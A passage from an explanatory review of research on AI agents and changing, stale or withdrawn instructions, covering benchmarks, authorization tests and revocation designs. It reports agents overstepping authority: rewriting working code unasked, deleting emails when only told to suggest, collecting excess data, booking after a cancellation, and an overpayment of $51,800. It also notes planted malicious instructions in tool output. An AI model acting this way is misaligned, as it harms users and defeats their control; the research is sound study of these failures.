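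The changes don't cause all of these failures, because some of the tasks are hard in any form. The researchers ran 30 tasks in which the user only adds requirements, both in stages and with everything stated at the start. Across the five models, giving the requirements in stages improved 32% of the results, worsened 28% and left the rest the same. This is consistent with the large losses in IntentFlux, where the user also withdraws and replaces requirements. When Ruth only adds to her instructions, everything she has already said remains true, so an agent that remembers all of it will do fine.

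Restating the goal helped, as it did in IntentFlux. On a subset of the tasks, DeepSeek met an average of 64.7% of the requirements. This rose to 71.8%, with fewer steps, when the researchers merged all the instructions so far into one updated request after each change. Restarting with a fresh browser lowered the average to 58.6% because the agent had to repeat work it had already done.

### Outdated instruction files

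Sometimes nobody tells the agent about a change, and it finds only signs of one. Programmers often forget to update the instruction files they write for coding agents. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company code repositories in which 73.8% of these files had not changed since they were added.

Xu and Wu built 40 small programming projects in which the instruction file called for one convention and all the existing code followed another. For example, the file might tell the agent to report progress with a simple "print" command, while every existing module used a logging system. Two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, then had to add a feature to each project, which meant choosing between the conventions four or five times. Of 720 such choices, 90.1% followed the file and 4.2% followed the code. (The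 rest followed neither.)

Claude Code pointed out the conflict in its final reply in 79 of its 80 runs, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs still followed the file. Codex CLI pointed out the conflict in only two of 80 runs. In 20 others, it rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

Xu and Wu next added a sentence to the user's own instruction file telling the agent to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation and to point out each disagreement. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Neither agent rewrote any existing code, and in every run both reported the conflicts they found.

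Their explanation is that the model ranks the two sources differently. It receives the instruction file as an instruction, but the code as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank tool output lower so that a stranger can't take control of an agent by hiding commands in a web page. The added sentence works because it is itself an instruction.

The code in this experiment was evidence that the team's practice had changed, but nobody had objected to the file or told the agent to stop following it. Suppose Ruth has told her agent to order whole milk every week, but for six months she has been adding oat milk to the basket herself. She has probably changed her mind, but the oat milk might be for a visitor and she hasn't withdrawn the instruction, so the agent should ask her. Xu and Wu's agents ran unattended and couldn't ask, so Claude Code's choice to follow the file and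 report the conflict was defensible. Codex CLI's rewrites are much harder to defend because they broke working code that nobody had asked it to touch.

The added sentence would also mislead agents in some projects. Xu and Wu designed their projects so that the file was always the outdated source, but a team that has just decided to adopt logging may write this in the file before anyone has converted the old code. An agent with the extra sentence would then keep using "print". The experiment shows that agents will follow a clear rule about which source takes precedence, but not that they can work out which source is out of date.

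### Exceeding an instruction that nobody has changed

Agents also depart from instructions that are still in force and that nobody has questioned. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026), by researchers at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere, tests for this. Its opening example closely resembles Yue's case. Emily asks her agent to suggest emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived and deleted some on its own. The deleted emails were only promotions, so she lost nothing she wanted, but she had authorized the agent only to make suggestions.

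The researchers collected 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions and turned them into 286 tasks. For each task, they specified in advance what counted as finishing it and which actions exceeded the user's authorization. In one task, the agent may read a programming forum to diagnose an error but may not post there from the user's account. The software didn't block the forbidden actions, and the agent could always finish without them.

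The researchers ran every task with four models, at low and high reasoning effort, in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. In 19.2% of them, the agent did something it had no authority to do. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one version of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one version of GLM 5.3. The true rates are probably higher, because the researchers counted only the actions they had listed beforehand.

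More reasoning made no difference overall. Agents took unauthorized actions in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. They also weren't clearly more cautious when the action would cause direct harm. They took it in 17.9% of those runs and in 20.8% of matched runs without such harm, a gap that could be due to chance. Ordinary pressures, which reached the agent through things like files, old notes and other people's messages, led to unauthorized actions more often (23.5%) than planted malicious instructions did (17.6%). Developers' hard work on defending agents against attackers may be part of the reason.

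Agents that asked the user something before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't ask. The difference remained after adjusting for the model, the software and the type of task, but agents weren't randomly assigned to ask, so those that asked may already have noticed the limit. Asking didn't always help, even though the simulated user refused any unauthorized action the agent proposed.

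A larger test, *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), covers 25,207 runs by 13 models, again without any attacker. The most common violation was collecting more data than the agent had permission to, usually early in the task. These results mean that an agent might break Ruth's $5,000 rule even if no one ever objects to the rule.

### Most tests assume that the latest instruction is right

IntentFlux and DynaRev both grade the agent against the user's requirements as they stand after her last change. This is reasonable for tickets and flights, and it matches the model developers' written rules, but it tests only how well an agent tracks instructions, not whether it can judge which ones to honor. If Ruth's frightened phone call were graded this way, the agent would have to break her earlier rule and send her savings to the stranger to pass.

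The same assumption underlies Drift-Bench++, a more realistic test from *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026), in which the simulated user can change her mind without announcing it. Sometimes she does so because a question from the agent made her reconsider. Whatever she wants afterwards becomes the new standard for success. By that standard, an assistant that talked Alice out of her health worries and then ordered the burger she now wanted would have succeeded.

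Some developers design their systems to favor newer information. *CALM* (2026) presents a memory system for agents and, for certain test questions, instructs the model to use the newest supported update whenever older and newer memories conflict. That works well when the agent needs Ruth's address after she has moved, but badly when the newest memory is a note the agent wrote after one exceptional payment.

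Models may also favor later text just because it comes later. *ConInstruct* (2025) put conflicting requirements into a single instruction and found that models were more likely to follow whichever came later. Two requirements in one message normally come from the same person at the same time, so the later one is no better evidence of what she currently wants. An agent with this tendency could appear to respect a change of mind when it was only responding to the order of the text.

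### Tests in which an earlier instruction should prevail

A few tests do reward an agent for keeping to an earlier instruction or promise, usually because the person who speaks later has no right to change it. The clearest example is in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026). Alice, whose office shares one AI agent, asks it to book a room once the agenda is final, and it promises to do so. Later, somebody tells it not to bother. The researchers kept the promise the same and varied who canceled it and how. In their view, only Alice, someone she has named or someone the office's policy authorizes can release the agent.

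An agent would fail this test if it always kept its promises or always obeyed the last speaker. The table gives results for six models when the agent had no written policy. The first column covers both direct cancellations and hints.

| Model | Dropped the promise, without asking Alice, after a message from a colleague or a bot | Kept the promise after Alice canceled it | Revived the canceled promise because a colleague said so |
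|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 19% | 39% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 39% | 67% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64% | 0% | 72% |
| gpt-6-luna | 58% | 8% | 72% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 28% | 0% | 8% |

The smaller models often disregarded Alice herself. A typical one replied that it understood and wouldn't book the room, and then booked it a few turns later when the agenda was ready. The larger Qwen model and gpt-6.1-sol never did this after her own direct cancellation, but they gave other people too much say. When a colleague directly told them to cancel, they dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs. (The 28% for gpt-6.1-sol is lower because it usually checked with Alice after a mere hint or a message from a bot.)

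The first column partly reflects plain forgetting. Llama dropped 64% of promises that nobody had canceled, so its 61% doesn't show that it was obeying anyone. The agent could also have checked with Alice by sending one short message, and usually it didn't. That weakens a possible defense of the larger models, which is that in most offices a colleague who says "don't bother" has a good reason.

Adding a paragraph that stated who may cancel a request almost eliminated these mistakes in gpt-6.1-sol and greatly reduced them in Qwen3.8-27B. It did little to stop the smaller models from carrying out promises that Alice had canceled. Like Xu and Wu's sentence, the paragraph worked best on models that could already keep track of events and lacked only a rule.

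In other tests, a new instruction replaces part of an earlier one and leaves the rest in force. In *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), agents assist a simulated bank employee who sometimes changes the amount or recipient of a payment. The agent must accept the change but still get approval for the exact payment before making it. Rupawalla checked nine tasks for violations of this approval requirement. Among attempts in which the agent made a payment, Gemini 4 Argon broke the requirement in 17 of 64, GPT-6.1 Sol in 13 of 63, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11 of 61, and Grok 4.7 in none of 67. In one attempt, Gemini saw that a revised request was still pending but transferred $51,800 anyway, although the bank had approved only $43,650.

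An older rule can also still apply to events that happened while it was in force. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) mixes current and outdated policies in a simulated payments company, and gives the example of an expired insurance policy that still covers an accident from before it expired. Claude Opus 5 completed 64.0% of the tasks without breaking any requirement, and GPT-6 Sol 61.3%. The tasks also involve deadlines, budgets and approvals, so these figures don't show how often an agent failed because it picked the wrong rule.

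Customer service tests require an agent to follow the company's policy over the customer's requests. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a well-known one, τ-bench, which counts any departure from the policy as an error. The company's instruction takes priority there because of its rank, as does the developer's instruction to the math tutor. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) comes closer to testing whether an agent will keep a commitment that has become inconvenient. Agents negotiated contracts with each other and then had to carry them out, but they often chose to break them when doing so served their narrow interests. However, a contract protects the other party, who may hold the agent to it, whereas Ruth's rule protects only her.

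None of these tests includes a principal who objects to her own earlier instruction when the circumstances might justify holding her to it. Such a test could borrow Wei and colleagues' method of keeping the words the same and changing the situation. In both versions, Ruth has set her $5,000 limit and now writes, "Send the $9,000, I know what I said last year." In one version, she has spent the past week comparing cars. In the other, she wrote ten minutes earlier that a man from the bank's fraud department was on the line and had told her not to hang up. An agent that pays both times, or refuses both times, gets half the test right without judging the situation.

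## How can a withdrawn instruction be kept from taking effect?

Even an agent that correctly accepts an objection may be unable to stop what it has already started. Suppose Ruth's agent is booking her a $3,000 cruise. It has reserved a cabin and sent a travel service a message to charge her card that night. At 6 p.m., Ruth changes her mind and tells the agent to cancel. The travel service acknowledges the cancellation, the agent's access token (the digital key to her travel account) stops working, and the agent's program closes. At 9 p.m., another computer at the travel service reads the original message, which has been waiting in a queue, and charges her $3,000.

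*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes the same sequence in general terms. All three signs that the work had stopped were accurate, but the charge could still happen.

| What the agent observes | What it shows | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The service acknowledges the cancellation | It received the request and may have tried to stop | The job, or another job it started, finishes anyway |
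| The token no longer works | Nobody can use that key again | A service completes work it accepted earlier without checking the key |
| The program has closed | That one program has stopped | Queued messages and scheduled jobs run on other computers |

### Cancellation and revocation

Canceling a job means asking for it to stop, while revoking permission means withdrawing the authority behind it. If Ruth cancels the cruise, her agent may still book her another one tomorrow. If she revokes its permission to book trips, it can't start another booking, but the revocation may not stop a job it has already handed to somebody else. She needs to do both if she has given up on traveling, but only needs to cancel if she just dislikes the ship.

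The technical standards that agents use offer few guarantees about cancellation. *Airlock* (2026) compares the stop controls in several of them. Under A2A, which lets agents pass tasks to one another, an agent tries to cancel a task, "but success is not guaranteed". Under MCP, which connects agents to tools, the receiver of a cancellation request "is not obligated to actually stop the work". A2A also has no command to cancel all tasks at once, so someone has to list them and cancel each one.

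This caution is reasonable, since a remote service may no longer be able to stop an action by the time the request arrives. But the controls in agent software are often less reliable than they sound. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that none of six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents fully prevented further actions after a run was paused, canceled or timed out.

### A barrier where the action would occur

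Zhu and Wang's remedy doesn't rely on the agent to stop. It puts the final check in the systems that would carry out the action. For Ruth's cruise, it would work roughly like this:

1. *Retire the old authority.* A permanent record marks the authorization behind the cruise as ended.
2. *Block new work.* From then on, nobody can use that authorization to start a task, pass one on or create a new key.
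3. *Place a barrier at each effect.* Every system that could complete the booking, such as the card processor, checks the authorization just before acting and refuses if it has ended.
4. *Account for work in transit.* Each message that one system hands to another has its own number, and the records must show whether the receiver accepted it, refused it or let it expire.
5. *Report the result.* The answer is "stopped", "not stopped" or "unknown".

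The barriers can't all be in place at the moment the authority ends. If the record changes at 6:00 and the card processor installs its barrier at 6:02, a charge made at 6:01 still stands. The processor must issue a receipt for that charge so that it appears in the final report.

The fourth step is necessary because every system can correctly report that it has no work left while a message is still in transit. The travel service might check its outgoing queue just before sending the message, and the card processor might check its incoming queue just before the message arrives. Comparing totals wouldn't be enough either, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

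If the travel service doesn't answer, or can't show that it has a barrier, the result is "unknown" no matter how much time passes. A service that has dropped the job may look exactly like one that will finish it at 9 p.m. The agent should tell Ruth that it doesn't know the result, so she can ask her bank to block the charge. It also shouldn't repeat a step just because it got no reply. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that a retry can duplicate an operation whose outcome is unknown, so Ruth may pay twice if the agent retries a payment.

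### Sparing work that somebody else has authorized

Deleting everything connected with Ruth's instruction would be a cruder remedy, because it could also cancel a booking that someone else was entitled to request. Suppose she and her brother had each told the travel service to book the hotel room they would share before sailing, and to pay from a joint account that either may use alone. He still wants the room, and he never needed her permission to book it.

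Under Zhu and Wang's method, the booking can continue on the authority of Ruth's brother. The service must check that his authorization is still valid and move the job to it in a single step, without changing what the job will do. Otherwise, if only Ruth had authorized a job, an agent could keep it running by relabeling it as her brother's. If the account required both their approvals, her withdrawal would end the booking, because his approval alone was never enough.

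Zhou and Zhang's system, VERA, also lets a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one independent authorization remains valid. Zhu and Wang's method also covers work that has already left the agent.

### What the tests covered

Zhu and Wang tested their method in 17 scenarios on a local system. No outside company took part, and the actions were just harmless records. In the main comparison, the agent had scheduled an action before anyone tried to stop it.

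| Response | Scenarios | What happened to the late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | It went through both times |
| Authority retired, but no barrier | 1 | It went through |
| Authority retired and barrier in place | 2 | The barrier blocked it both times |

The barrier also held after the system restarted and when a second program tried to act on an outdated copy of the records. A separately written checking program confirmed the results in all 17 scenarios and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified.

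The comparison shows that the barrier stopped the late action, since retiring the authority without one didn't stop it. It doesn't show that the method works with real banks and travel companies, which would first have to install barriers. In *Airlock*'s comparison, none of the existing controls checks an action at the point where it takes effect, and Ruth's agent can't force other companies to add such checks. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that when several organizations put agents into a shared environment, no single organization can control the whole system.

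The method also can't undo what the agent has already done. If the charge went through at 6:01, a refund is a separate task that needs its own authorization. If the agent has already sent Ruth's passport details to the cruise line, revoking its authority won't remove them from the company's records.

### Writing an instruction with clear limits

Some of these problems are easier to prevent when Ruth first gives an instruction. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* calls the record of what an agent may do for its principal a *mandate*. A mandate covers goals, scope, duration, risk tolerance and other constraints. Even a thermostat setting counts as a minimal mandate.

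Mandates for payments are already quite detailed. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is an open standard for agents that buy things. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for at most $1,000. Because she won't be present for the purchase, the agent first restates its understanding of her request. She approves this on a screen that no language model controls, and her approval produces a signed mandate. The seller and the payment companies can then check the purchase against the mandate without relying on the agent's account of what she wanted.

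An AP2 mandate can list the allowed payees and set a range for the amount of each payment, a total budget, and how often the agent may pay. Ruth's $5,000 rule is vaguer. A list of names would settle whether the builder counts as a "new payee", and a total budget would stop the agent from paying a stranger $9,000 in two transfers of $4,500.

Giving an instruction a short life limits the damage if a revocation never arrives. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol* recommends that a mandate for a purchase made in the user's absence expire as soon as possible while leaving the agent time to finish. One sample mandate lasts an hour. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem that a short life helps with: an agent may still be able to use a person's consent after the situation in which she gave it has changed.

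The same advice would be dangerous for an instruction that protects Ruth. If a permission expires too early, her agent does too little and has to ask again, but if her $5,000 limit does, she loses its protection and may not notice. The agent should remind her to review a limit like this on a set date and keep it in force until she answers.

**Fresh confirmation.** *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes giving agents standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks whose effects are easy to reverse. For high-stakes tasks, an agent would get permission only when it needs it and only for that task, with a person's approval where appropriate. Ruth's agent could reorder her groceries every week without asking. But if she told it in January to sell her piano in June, it should check with her in June before accepting an offer.

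An earlier version of AP2 let the user record whether she had to confirm the final shopping cart and whether the purchase had to be refundable. If Ruth insists on a refundable cabin, her agent has less need to interrupt her before booking, because she can still change her mind afterwards.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes enforcing such choices with software that sits between an agent and its tools. Ruth's mandate would mark each kind of action as automatic, forbidden or requiring her confirmation, and the software would refuse anything the mandate didn't allow. If her agent passed work to a second agent, the second could not get broader permissions, a later expiry date or a weaker confirmation requirement. The software would also refuse to act if its list of revocations was too old. This is safer than assuming that nothing has been revoked, but an outage could then stop Ruth's insurance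 payment. Racioppi was still building the system and reported no test results.

In Racioppi's design, either the principal or someone in a supervising role can revoke a mandate. Ruth could give her son that role, so that he could stop her agent from making payments but couldn't approve any. If he noticed strange charges while she was in the hospital, he could stop the payments, and she could easily restart them if he was wrong.

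Other companies may rely on the agent's apparent authority until they hear of a revocation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) therefore proposes sending every revocation directly to their systems, which would then refuse to deal with the agent. Until such systems exist, the instruction should at least name the people and companies the agent has to notify. Zhang and Xu argue in *Delegation Rights* (2026) that online platforms should have to admit certified AI agents to users' accounts, but only if the agents meet requirements such as letting users revoke their access.

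The instruction can also specify what Ruth owes if she changes her mind. Tomašev and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on compensation for canceled tasks. Suppose her agent hires a translator to work on family letters for ten hours, and she cancels after six. If the contract already covers cancellation, the translator gets paid for his time and has no reason to insist that the job continue.

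**Limits that survive the principal's own objection.** Most of these tools help a principal take permissions away, but Ruth's clause, "even if I later tell you otherwise", is meant to make one harder to grant. Under Racioppi's system, her $5,000 limit would be the absence of any permission for larger transfers to new payees. To pay the car dealer, she would sign a new mandate, and the software would let the payment through. A signature, like a passcode, does not protect her if the stranger on the phone persuades her to sign, and no field in Racioppi's mandate records whether she wanted the old limit to hold in that case.

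Ruth would have to put this in the instruction herself. If she chose a one-day wait, she might write: "Refuse transfers above $5,000 to anyone who isn't on my list. If I ask for an exception or want to change this rule, wait a day and then ask me again. If I tell you to stop a payment, stop it immediately."
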